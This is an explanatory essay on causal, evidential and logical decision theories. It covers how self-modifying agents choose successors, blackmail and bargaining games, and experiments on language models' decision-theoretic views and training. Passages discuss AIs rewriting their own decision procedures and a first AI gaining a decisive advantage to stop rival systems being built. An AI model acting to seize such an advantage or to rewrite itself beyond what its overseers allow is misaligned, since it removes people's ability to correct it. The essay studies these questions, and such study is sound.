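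Yudkowsky had argued against this kind of plan in 2012. He granted that an AI could in principle answer a philosophical question that its makers cannot, but he doubted that they could know beforehand that a given computation would produce the right answer. He thought philosophical problems are hard because we don't know which procedure would solve them, and that if we knew, we could probably carry it out ourselves with little computing power. To illustrate, he asked readers to imagine somebody announcing a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will.

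They disagree about whether we can recognise a good method without already knowing the answers it should give. Dai's comparison with factoring only partly supports him, because anyone can check a proposed factor by dividing, and there is no similar check for a decision theory. He is far from confident, and considers an AI that does philosophy badly a serious risk. For instance, an AI that only imitated philosophers' published arguments could miss unspoken changes in how philosophers judge an argument. One reader proposed building successively better models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test.

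In *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, an interview by the research organisation Forethought, he discusses whether AIs' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful. Philosophy needs no experiments, so it could progress quickly. Machines can presumably mimic whatever enables humans to know things about philosophy, and superintelligent AIs could devise ways of producing philosophically competent ones. These are reasons to expect skilful reasoning, but they don't show that skilful reasoners with different starting points would reach the same theory. Some people in these discussions suspect that there is no single correct way to do philosophy.

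### Reasoners who have not made up their minds

An agent that is undecided between theories has no settled theory to protect, so one might expect its history not to affect its successor. Soares has discussed such people in notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He distinguishes a whole person from the small part that makes decisions. Soares settled on LDT long ago, so a predictor can foresee what he will do in a simple problem while knowing almost nothing else about him. Somebody wavering between CDT and LDT is harder to predict, because their choice depends on their temperament and on the arguments they happen to have just heard.

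One reader replied that even this person may have reason to install a successor marked by their own past. Suppose a predictor knows what each theory recommends but has no idea which one the person will adopt. She thinks the two equally likely, and so fills the opaque box with a probability of one half. The person now considers two successors:

| Successor | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| LDT, without regard to its history | $500,000 |
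| LDT, with an exception for this predictor | $501,000 |

The first successor takes one box. It reasons that the predictor has computed what LDT recommends and would have had no reason to fill the box if LDT recommended taking both. That reasoning applies to an agent running LDT, but the undecided person isn't running it yet. Their choice now is not evidence about whether the predictor filled the box, so they gain $1,000 by adding the exception.

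The exception is fragile. If the predictor guessed such people's choices correctly even 51% of the time, becoming a one-boxer would be correlated with a two-percentage-point higher chance of getting the million, a difference worth $20,000 on average. An undecided person who gave weight to that correlation would then drop the exception. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* argues that humans hardly face this problem, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail to distinguish such similar dispositions.

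The two kinds of change still lead to different results when the predictor knows nothing about the person. Someone who picks a successor for what it will earn adds the exception and expects $501,000. Someone convinced by argument that LDT is correct, with no exception for its own history, takes one box and expects $500,000.

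## Whether others can exploit a successor's origin

The causal successor does badly against anyone who predicted its behaviour from code it has since replaced. The predictor in Newcomb's problem gains nothing from its doing badly, but a blackmailer or a trading partner might. How much the successor's origin matters in practice depends largely on whether such people could keep taking money from it.

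### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein reuse the wealthy AI agent and the honest researcher from Evidential Blackmail. The researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its source code. This time he has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He hates risk, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

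Once the researcher has released the virus, a CDT agent pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. He foresees this, so he releases the virus. If the agent can rewrite itself before he reads its code, it adopts a policy of refusing to pay, because this causes him to leave it alone.

In the version called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets its chance to rewrite itself. He has not yet decided whether to release the virus. He allows for the rewriting by working out what a copy running the original code would do with the same chance. Suppose the agent is considering a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. Its losses would be:

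| | The copy would accept the patch | The copy would decline the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts | nothing | $150 million |
| The agent declines | nothing | $100 million |

The agent's choice has no causal effect on the copy's, so a CDT agent treats the column as fixed. The patch makes no difference in the left column and costs $50 million in the right one, so the agent declines it. The copy declines for the same reason, and the researcher releases the virus and collects his money. An LDT agent knows that it and the copy will choose alike, so it accepts the patch, because they lose nothing if both accept and $100 million if both decline.

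The CDT agent might even pay to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if it is certain the copy would decline, it would pay as much as $49 million, since even after paying that it would lose $149 million in total instead of $150 million. If it thought there was only a 60% chance that the copy would decline, the patch would cost it $30 million on average, so it would pay at most that much.

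An earlier opportunity to rewrite itself doesn't help if the agent expects the researcher to get the original version of its code anyway. Soares and Fallenstein add that an updateless version of CDT would also pay. One reader suggested a rule that an agent should act as though it had made its commitments before it existed. An agent with that rule would refuse to pay, but a CDT agent has no causal reason to adopt it, so a designer would have to build it in from the start.

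All this follows from the definition of CDT if the researcher relies only on the old code, but that is a demanding assumption. Suppose the copy would decline, but with probability x the researcher will read the agent's current code instead. The patch then saves $100 million with probability x and costs $50 million otherwise, so the CDT agent accepts it if x is above one third. The threshold is the same if x is the probability the agent assigns to being the researcher's simulation, as long as it cares about the real agent's money. In Newcomb's problem, a chance of about 0.1% was enough to make a CDT agent install one-boxing, so such doubts protect it much less against blackmail.

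*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two other scenarios in which CDT agents voluntarily lose money. In one, the agent makes a single choice and loses on average. The other extends this to a Dutch book, a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. In both, the agent still follows CDT when it chooses, so neither scenario shows what a successor would lose.

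### Splitting ten dollars

In his 2018 argument with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky made a broader claim about ordinary bargaining. His example was the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split $10 with a responder. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Arbital compares this to the only seller of a used car in town meeting the only buyer. If the car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, they have $3,000 to divide and no market price to go by.

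A CDT responder accepts any positive offer, because refusing would gain it nothing. *Ultimatum Game* analyzes players who know each other's algorithms and split $10 in whole dollars. An LDT proposer offers a CDT responder $1 and keeps $9. When the roles are reversed, the CDT proposer simulates the LDT responder, finds that it rejects any offer below $9, and offers $9.

In Yudkowsky's version, the agents split $10. He claimed that an LDT agent would predictably refuse any offer below $9.99 from a CDT agent or from any successor the CDT agent built. The CDT agent would foresee that the LDT agent would ignore any attempt to make the successor unexploitable. Because the CDT agent would see no way to change this, it would build a successor that gives in. In every deal like the car sale, that successor would keep about $3 of the $3,000.

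The steps of this argument have very different support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A CDT agent accepts the smallest positive offer if nothing else depends on its answer | Follows from the definition of CDT |
| An LDT agent takes nearly everything from a CDT agent if each knows the other's algorithm | *Ultimatum Game* argues for this informally |
| The LDT agent would refuse just as firmly if the successor's code said never to give in | Yudkowsky asserts this |
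| A CDT agent that is certain of this builds a successor that gives in | Follows from how a CDT agent scores policies |

The asserted step requires that the LDT agent know a CDT agent built the successor, that the CDT agent be able to predict the LDT agent's policy when it builds the successor, and that the LDT agent really be willing to walk away with nothing.

The CDT agent will build a successor that gives in only if it is very confident that its rival will ignore the successor's code. Suppose it thinks the rival will do so with probability v, and will otherwise read the code and take the best deal available. A successor that never gives up more than half earns $5 × (1 − v) on average, while one that gives in earns a cent. The CDT agent therefore builds the firm successor unless v is above 99.8%. If the rival demanded only $9, giving in would earn a dollar, and the threshold would fall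 to 80%. So the more the rival demands, the more certain the CDT agent must be that the rival won't back down.

### Who counts as a descendant

Cohen asked how an LDT agent would decide which later agents to treat as the CDT agent's descendants. The descendants can't be all the agents created after a CDT agent existed, because some humans have presumably followed CDT already, so every future agent would qualify. Cohen imagined an LDT system with a human creator whose ancestor followed CDT, and asked whether later LDT agents would offer this system only one cent.

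If the causal successor is a particular algorithm, as Yudkowsky replied, a rival could recognise it by its code. But then a CDT agent has a causal reason to build something else. As Cohen pointed out, if LDT agents treat any kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind. For example, if they split evenly with plain LDT agents, the CDT agent gains $4.99 per game by building one. This seems to be a good reply to a rival that looks only at code. To exploit the successor, the rival would have to refuse better terms to anything a CDT agent built to get them, however it was programmed.

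Deterrence is a possible reason to treat a successor differently because of its origin. In a later forum discussion, somebody imagined a player who turns into a rock with an ultimatum written on it. Refusing the ultimatum makes sense even though the rock's demand can no longer change, because the refusal is meant to discourage players from becoming rocks. *Ultimatum Game* likewise distinguishes a robot that somebody designed to reject offers below $9 from a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since turning down the grain would influence nobody.

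This approach depends on whether somebody built the agent to change what others would offer it. That would exempt Cohen's system with the distant CDT ancestor. But it would also apply to many agents that no CDT agent helped build, and the rival would need to know why someone wrote the code. The approach also gives an LDT agent a reason to resist unfair demands, but doesn't explain why it should hold out for $9.99 against a successor that asks for half.

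### Hiding the past

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the 2018 discussion, objected that the LDT agent would have to know the successor's history to exploit it. Linsefors argued that, with the right changes to its code, the successor could avoid exploitation by tricking the LDT agent into believing that the successor had always been like an LDT agent, or just by leaving it unsure.

Leaving the rival unsure may well be enough. A rival that insists on $9.99 gets it from agents that give in and nothing from agents that stand firm, whereas a rival that settles for half gets $5 from both. The rival therefore expects to make more by insisting only if it thinks this agent is more than about 50% likely to give in.

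Hiding a successor's origin has causal effects on what rivals later learn, so a CDT agent would have a reason to do it. But a rival that can read the successor's current code will see whether it gives in, whatever its history, so the successor must actually be willing to refuse low offers. Agents with nothing to hide might also publish their histories, which would make secrecy look suspicious. And concealment comes too late against somebody who already has the original code, like the researcher in Retro Blackmail.

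### Whether the exploiter would hold firm

Once the researcher releases the virus, he needs no resolve, because it activates by itself unless he is paid. An LDT bargainer, however, has to turn down money every time a successor stands firm. Yudkowsky and Soares think an FDT agent can stick to such a costly policy. In their example, it refuses to pay even when it knows that the blackmailer wrongly predicted that it would pay. They say that FDT is stable under self-modification in fair problems "so far as we know", but don't claim to have proved it.

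Even if LDT agents can keep such commitments, they may not make this one. If CDT agents are sure that their rivals will insist on $9.99, they build successors that give in, and the rivals do best by insisting. If they expect rivals to settle for half, they build successors that stand firm, and the rivals do best by settling. Either expectation leads to the behavior that confirms it, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show why the first should prevail.

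At least one formal version of LDT sometimes gives in. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, both get nothing. A human who has heard that the other player is an excellent predictor writes 9. The other player is an updateless agent that chooses by searching for proofs about the outcome of each policy. It simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1.

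Soares and Fallenstein are uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse. A reader objected that a sensible updateless agent would want a reputation for resisting such bullying. The reply was that an ideal theory should reason this way, but the proof-based agent by definition doesn't, and the hard part is writing down an algorithm that does. *Ultimatum Game* uses the same kind of agent to show how LDT takes $9 from a CDT proposer. Slepnev's game suggests that this kind of agent would also concede $9 to a causal successor that had locked in its own demand.

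*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a result about a related game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Mutual cooperation can also be an equilibrium, for example if both players submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. So being able to read each other's code does not by itself determine how the players will behave. The theorem doesn't cover the Ultimatum Game, but it is a reason to doubt that transparency alone would lead to the $9.99 split.

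Nobody has derived what two LDT agents would do in the Ultimatum Game. Each would like to be unable to change its demand, like a rock with the demand written on it, but if both were, they would get nothing. Yudkowsky informally suggests that a responder should accept any offer it considers fair, say $5, and sometimes refuse lower ones. It might accept $4 about 83% of the time, so that a proposer who offered $4 would average slightly less than $5. A proposer facing a robot built to demand $9 would offer that much at most 55% of the time, so the robot would also average less than $5. This rule doesn't depend on ancestry, so a causal successor could follow it too. Its CDT parent would have reason to install the rule if rivals were likely enough to respond to the new code.

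*The Commitment Races problem* explains why agents may not reach such an arrangement. An agent that considers only the consequences of its choices will yield to anyone whose commitment it already knows about, so each agent wants to commit before learning about the other. Agents that hurry may make bad commitments. In one example, two AIs rewrite themselves to punish bullying but use different definitions of a fair demand, and they go to war when they meet years later. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a similar concern about AIs that can each bind a successor. If an LDT agent were committed to $9.99 and a causal successor to half, their commitments would conflict and neither would get anything.

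### A first system without rivals

Cohen also argued that the first very capable AI need never meet such a rival. If its abilities were unlimited, it would gain a decisive advantage and stop anyone from building a challenger. If they were limited, Cohen would count the outcome as a success only if the AI could still prevent challengers, in which case a better decision theory would add nothing. Cohen put the chance of a good outcome above 99% for a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals.

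Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought people could plausibly use a CDT agent for a limited first task, as long as it considered only matters near in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely rewrite itself. He objected to giving a CDT agent an open-ended task. When Cohen asked whether an unrestricted agent could make itself unexploitable before any rival existed, Yudkowsky said no, arguing that a later LDT agent would ignore the change. That answer relies on the same unproved step as before.

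Cohen's argument works for rivals that the first system can reach and stop. It doesn't cover civilisations too far away for it to stop, or somebody who copied the system's code while the system was still weak. Cohen also assumed, without giving evidence, that the first system would gain a decisive advantage.

### Evidential successors

An evidential successor does better than the causal successor in Retro Blackmail, though Soares and Fallenstein don't derive what it would do about blackmail. An EDT agent that does not yet know whether the virus is out treats accepting the patch as evidence that the copy would accept it too. It accepts because it expects to lose nothing with the patch and $100 million without it. If the researcher is a less reliable predictor, the agent still accepts as long as doing so lowers the probability of the virus to less than two-thirds of what it would otherwise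 be.

The evidential successor's weakness lies in what its parent had already learned. If the researcher releases the virus and announces it before the agent can rewrite itself, accepting the patch would only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. The EDT agent declines the patch and pays, and a researcher who foresees this has a reason to strike early. The table shows whether each successor pays this researcher, assuming that he correctly foresees any rewriting that comes after he takes the code:

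| When the agent can first rewrite itself | Causal successor | Evidential successor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the researcher reads the code he will rely on | refuses | refuses |
| After he has the original code, with the release still unknown | pays | refuses |
| After the agent has learned of the release | pays | pays |

An updateless LDT agent refuses in every row. Soares and Fallenstein show how their proof-based agent would reach this result. It looks for a proof that some policy leads to no loss, and finds one for refusing. They assume it has unlimited power to search for proofs, so it is an idealized agent that no one could run as a program.

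The same holds for bargaining. *Ultimatum Game* says that EDT agents, like CDT agents, concede $9 to an LDT agent because they have already simulated it and know its policy. An EDT agent that rewrites itself before learning a rival's policy can treat its own firmness as evidence that a rival able to predict its behavior will demand less, so it can adopt a policy of refusing unfair splits. It therefore has reason to rewrite itself before it studies its rivals. Arbital lists reluctance to learn the other player's code among the problems that come from giving in to blackmail. If an EDT agent already knew its rivals' commitments when it first became able to rewrite itself, it would be too late to adopt this policy, and its successor would keep giving in to those rivals.

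## Agents that first reflect on decision theory after long training

An agent does best to rewrite itself before anybody has copied its code and before it learns what others will do. Current AI systems don't get that chance. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts human text, and then so that it earns rewards on various tasks. The model can reason about decision theory only late in this process. By then it knows a lot about the world, its developers have saved checkpoints (copies of the weights from earlier stages), and other people may have studied its behaviour. Training has also influenced how it chooses, so the theory it would use to judge successors depends partly on the rewards it received.

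### A release in January and a rewrite in June

Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in June the model gains the ability to replace its decision procedure and does so. In July, two predictors each offer it Newcomb's problem with the usual payoffs. The January predictor uses only the weights it downloaded at release, while the June predictor reads the rewritten weights. Both fill their boxes in July.

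If the model follows CDT, its successor takes one box from the June predictor and both boxes from the January predictor. As with the early and late scans, the rewrite can affect what the June predictor reads but not what the January predictor reads. The January predictor fills her box after the rewrite, but she bases her prediction on the January weights. If the model had rewritten itself before its release, its successor would have taken one box from each predictor.

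An EDT model also installs one-boxing for the June predictor. Its policy towards the January predictor depends on how strongly its choice in June is evidence about the January weights. Suppose the January predictor gives the problem to the January copy once and puts $1 million in the box if the copy picks one box. The model thinks it equally likely that the copy does this 90% of the time or 30% of the time. Installing one-boxing would raise the probability of the higher rate to 60%, and installing two-boxing would lower it to 40%. The probability that the box contains the million would then be 66% if the model installs one-boxing and 54% if it installs two-boxing. The difference is worth $120,000 in expectation, which is more than the $1,000 gained by two-boxing, so the model's successor one-boxes.

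But anyone with the January weights can run them, including the model. If the model has given the January copy the problem 1,000 times and the copy took one box 900 times, the model expects the million with a probability of 90% whatever it installs, so it installs two-boxing. It may not need to run the copy, because users publish what released models write and the model may have read it. An EDT model that has not yet seen such records has reason to rewrite itself before it looks at them.

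| What the predictor uses | Causal successor | Evidential successor |
|---|---|---|
| June weights, read after the rewrite | one box | one box |
| January weights, whose behaviour the model doesn't know | both boxes | one box |
| January weights, whose behaviour the model knows | both boxes | both boxes |

A released model also runs as many instances at once. A CDT model rewrites them to cooperate with each other if the June rewrite applies to all of them, but not if each instance can rewrite only itself. An EDT model that expects its instances to reason alike rewrites them to cooperate in both cases. A model with public weights will keep interacting with January copies on other people's computers, and no later rewrite will change those copies.

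### Beliefs from before training

An updateless agent would avoid some of these losses by choosing the policy that looked best before it learned so much. A trained model might try to do the same after training, by working out what it believed beforehand and acting on those beliefs.

The agent may have no original beliefs or preferences to recover. A network starts with random weights, so its first predictions are meaningless. The earliest checkpoint with anything like beliefs has already been trained on a large share of what people have written, so it may already contain the facts that the agent wants to set aside. That checkpoint also has no settled preferences, since it can continue the writing of people who want quite different things. Meacham's second formula would avoid the need for early preferences by combining old beliefs with present utilities, but the agent would still have to decide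 which checkpoint's beliefs are its own.

Earlier beliefs about recent facts are easier to recover. Suppose the coin for a counterfactual mugging was tossed in March, and by June the model has read that it landed tails. Its January checkpoint has not, and would presumably output one half if asked for the probability of heads. The June model can then calculate that, by its January beliefs, a policy of paying $100 was worth $4,950.

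This calculation gives a CDT or EDT model no reason to pay. Both score policies using everything they have observed by June, including the tails, so paying just loses $100. The model can use the old probability to work out what an updateless agent would have done in its place, but it has a reason to imitate that agent only if doing so will affect, or is evidence about, something it still doesn't know. It would have such a reason if a mugger had yet to examine it and was going to toss new coins, but then it would favour a policy of paying on its June beliefs alone. So the model would act on its recovered beliefs only if training had made it updateless or an argument had persuaded it to become updateless.

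Even then, the model would have to separate what it has learned from how well it reasons, and the same weights store both. The January checkpoint may reason too poorly to compare policies. The model could use the checkpoint's probabilities in its own better reasoning, but no earlier version of the model held the resulting mix of views. If the checkpoint's answers also varied with the wording of the question, two attempts at the reconstruction could favour different policies.

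### Learning from reward in Newcomb's problem

The decision theory that a model starts from when it first reflects depends on its training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various acts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the acts that earned more. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues analyzed "value-based" learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward from each act, in settings where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts.

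In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the learner takes one box but cannot foresee any particular choice. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p, and the other box always holds 5. Taking one box then earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. At every stage, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns more, so it takes both more often and p falls. Its average reward, 5 + 5p, drops towards 5 as p approaches zero, although a learner that always took one box would earn 10.

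Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that an agent following it has no better act available. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee and on whether the learner explores. If the predictor foresees each individual act with a fixed accuracy, the learner faces an ordinary problem in which one-boxing earns more on average, so a value-based learner should come to prefer it. A learner that never tries taking both boxes can keep taking one indefinitely, because it never discovers the extra 5.

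Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner nearly always picks whichever act currently looks best and occasionally picks another at random, so it never mixes the two equally. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts in which a learner that randomises more smoothly still drifts away from the only ratifiable policy. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce CDT agents, though it does push towards two-boxing when the predictor responds to the learner's general tendencies.

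### Training Kimi against itself

Those theorems concern acts. Training on games might change how a language model acts without changing its opinions about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, describes an experiment on this question with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6.

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or cut it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and its score depends on whether the haiku mentions a river. Both players get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 2 in half of the prompts and 10 in the other half. The prompts avoided words such as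 "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway.

At each step of training, Kimi produced 16 responses to each prompt. The experimenters scored each response by the average number of points its move would earn against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far that score was above or below the group's average. Suppose 90% of the responses cooperate and the temptation is 2. A cooperator then averages about 0.8, a defector about 1.8, and the group 0.9, so training makes defection more likely, as it does at any level of cooperation. With this payoff, the group's average score equals the share of responses that cooperate, so the average falls as training proceeds.

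Training converged after 70 steps. In the sample responses to the stallholder prompt from steps 1 and 35, the agent reasons that the other vendor will make the same choice, and holds its price. In the step 70 response, the agent notes that the vendors are identical, argues that slashing the price pays more whatever the other vendor does, and slashes it.

Training also changed Kimi's opinions. The experimenters asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. They also asked it the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a collection of Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and others began in 2024. On 24 questions its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 were dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract, so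 the change extended well beyond the game used in training.

Further questions gave a less tidy picture:

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers CDT to EDT, when told that LessWrong users favour one-boxing | 11.8% | 25.4% |
| Cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

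Most LessWrong users favour cooperating, so the last two rows are hard to reconcile if Kimi has a single view. When the question mentioned the forum, Kimi's reasoning tended to end in agreement with its users. Training seems to have changed which arguments Kimi uses more than it gave Kimi a fixed theory.

The payoffs also complicate the result, because always cooperating isn't the best shared policy for the copies when the temptation payoff is 10. They would average about 2.5 points each if they all cooperated 56% of the time, but only 1 if they always cooperated. An agent choosing a policy for all its copies would therefore defect fairly often in those prompts. The payoffs can't explain why Kimi came to defect consistently, or why it named CDT more often when nobody mentioned a game.

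The experimenters say they designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of how large it would be in commercial training. They think it very unlikely that companies train models on games this close to the twin dilemma. The pressure towards CDT may be weaker in more varied settings with many agents, but such training may also last much longer.

### Other ways to score the same game

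Some readers of the Kimi experiment thought that an algorithm that lowers its own average score had failed. Others replied that standard methods are supposed to do this, because they improve a policy while holding the other copies fixed. The final Kimi would do better than the original against any given opponent.

A different scoring rule would change which moves training favours. Suppose developers reward all the copies for their combined score. If the temptation is 2, two cooperators earn 2 between them and any other pair earns at most 1, so training favours cooperation. If it is 10, a cooperator and a defector earn 9 between them, so the same rule would favour a mixture of the two moves. A method that randomly alters the weights and keeps the versions that score best against their own copies could also favour cooperators. The result of training also depends on the person or program that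 gives the scores. Oesterheld (2019) models a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it after it has acted. One reader pointed out that an overseer would train the agent to take one box if it saw the agent do so, inferred that the box was probably full, and scored the agent on that expectation.

The readers also disagreed about what commercial pressure would produce. One argued that AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models coordinate with each other, which should push training away from CDT. Another replied that every such incentive is compatible with models that behave like the causal successor, since a company benefits when its own models cooperate with each other but not when they cooperate with similar agents beyond anybody's causal reach. One response was that a model trained to cooperate with its twins would probably learn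 a theory it had already read about, such as EDT or FDT, and would be much less likely to learn the causal successor's rule. Another suggestion was that a model could learn to act as its developer would want all its copies to act. It would then be updateless from the developer's standpoint and would inherit whatever decision theory the developer had.

### A record of one's own behaviour

Long training and use also give a model information about itself, which affects what EDT recommends. The Kimi experimenters illustrate this with their own game, using the temptation of 2. If a model is sure that it either always or never cooperates, its move reveals its twin's, so EDT recommends cooperating, which earns 1 point instead of 0. If it instead considers every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely, cooperating once raises its estimate of the rate to two thirds and defecting lowers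 it to one third. It expects 1/3 of a point from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so it defects. If it knows its rate exactly, its move gives it no information about its twin's, and defecting is better by 1 point.

An EDT model that has studied thousands of its own past games may defect against its twins just as a CDT model would, because its choice no longer gives it evidence about theirs. The first time it chooses a successor, however, its past games don't show which one it will pick, so its choice can still be evidence about what the other instances will install. It may then install a successor that cooperates, even though it has been defecting itself. This evidence also disappears once many instances have chosen and the model has read about the results.

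### Learners that predict themselves

Reinforcement learning usually treats an agent's policy as separate from the world the agent is learning about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework without this separation. Its "embedded" agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent, and predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe.

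Such an agent treats its own acts as evidence about other agents. If it thinks that a second agent came from the same base model, then noticing that it is about to cooperate makes it more confident that the other will too. It reasons as EDT recommends, and cooperates with an exact twin. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents' behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how closely its behaviour matches that of others.

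In the most general version, the agent gives simpler universes a higher prior probability. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both similar agents. The agent therefore expects others to resemble it somewhat before it has met any of them. This version relies on an idealised mathematical oracle, so it describes a limiting case rather than a program that a company could train.

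The framework is still relevant to language models, because they learn to predict text that includes agents' actions, and during use they predict their own next words. Meulemans and colleagues observe that developers typically treat this predictive ability only as a starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. A model could therefore acquire evidential habits when it learns to predict and causal habits when it learns from rewards. Nobody has worked out which habits would prevail after long training of both kinds, and the Kimi experiment measured the effect of only a short period of one kind.

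### What current models say

Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the full DTBench collection as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 measure what the model itself favours. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407 questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of them correctly. Confusion about the theories can therefore no longer explain much of the strongest models' statements about them.

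These models mostly reject CDT. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory, each named functional decision theory in all 100 attempts. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll, found every major model willing to take one box. Anthropic reported in 2026 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. The DTBench researchers had found the same trend earlier.

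The benchmark provides little evidence about which rival of CDT the models prefer, because EDT and FDT agree on most of its questions. It has no questions designed to separate agents that update from agents that don't. Some of its questions also measure other things. Emery Cooper, who helped to build it, examined the answers on which Claude Opus 4.7 departed from EDT and set aside 16 as confounded. One was about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her learning program will produce an agent closer to CDT than to EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no, which counts as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily answer the same way. The remaining departures included 13 on questions where Cooper thinks EDT, its updateless version and FDT all agree, so the model's support for these theories was strong but not uniform.

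It is unclear where the models' opinions come from. Models are trained on a good deal of writing by LessWrong members, who favour one-boxing. One reader of the Kimi experiment suspected that a model answers "FDT" because people who ask about decision theory tend to like it, and that the same network could give almost any theory as its answer to a different questioner. The shift towards EDT in stronger models is also puzzling if reinforcement learning pushes towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers took this shift as a sign that companies have not yet done much of the kind of training that would push models towards CDT.

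### What current models choose

A model's opinions are a poor guide to its behavior if it acts differently when it has something to gain. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine models into a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level of similarity.

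When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected practically every time. When it did, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Choices as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | From always defecting at 0% to always cooperating, reached between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level, including 100% |
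| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to never |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

Kundu and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of five of the models, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma. Individual gain was an important consideration throughout, and concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent, which suggests that the models that cooperated were not being generous. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning contained the argument that similar players will choose alike. GPT 5.4 mini tended to use the causal argument, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whom its own choice could not influence.

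The models also had to guess what a player who failed to match them would do, and most often they assumed that it would defect. Under that assumption, in the earlier dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, where b is the probability that the other player matches the agent's move to cooperate. The agent therefore cooperates if b is above one half. If a player who doesn't match always does the opposite, the threshold is 75%, as calculated earlier. Two models that both reason evidentially can therefore act differently at the same level of similarity if they make different guesses about a player who doesn't match.

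Other results make it doubtful that the cooperating models were applying EDT carefully. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same information as a measure of difference. Kundu and colleagues also tested mainly small or cheap models, so their results don't show how the strongest current models would play.

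Kimi K2.6, which appears in both experiments, cooperated with sufficiently similar players before it was trained on the twin dilemma and defected against exact twins afterwards. For this model at least, 70 steps of training were enough to change its behavior and, to a lesser extent, what it said.

### What a model would install

Neither kind of evidence settles what a model would do if it could rewrite itself. A model might defect out of a habit that it would remove on reflection, or it might praise FDT and still write a successor that treats old predictions as fixed. No published experiment appears to have tested which decision theory a model would install.

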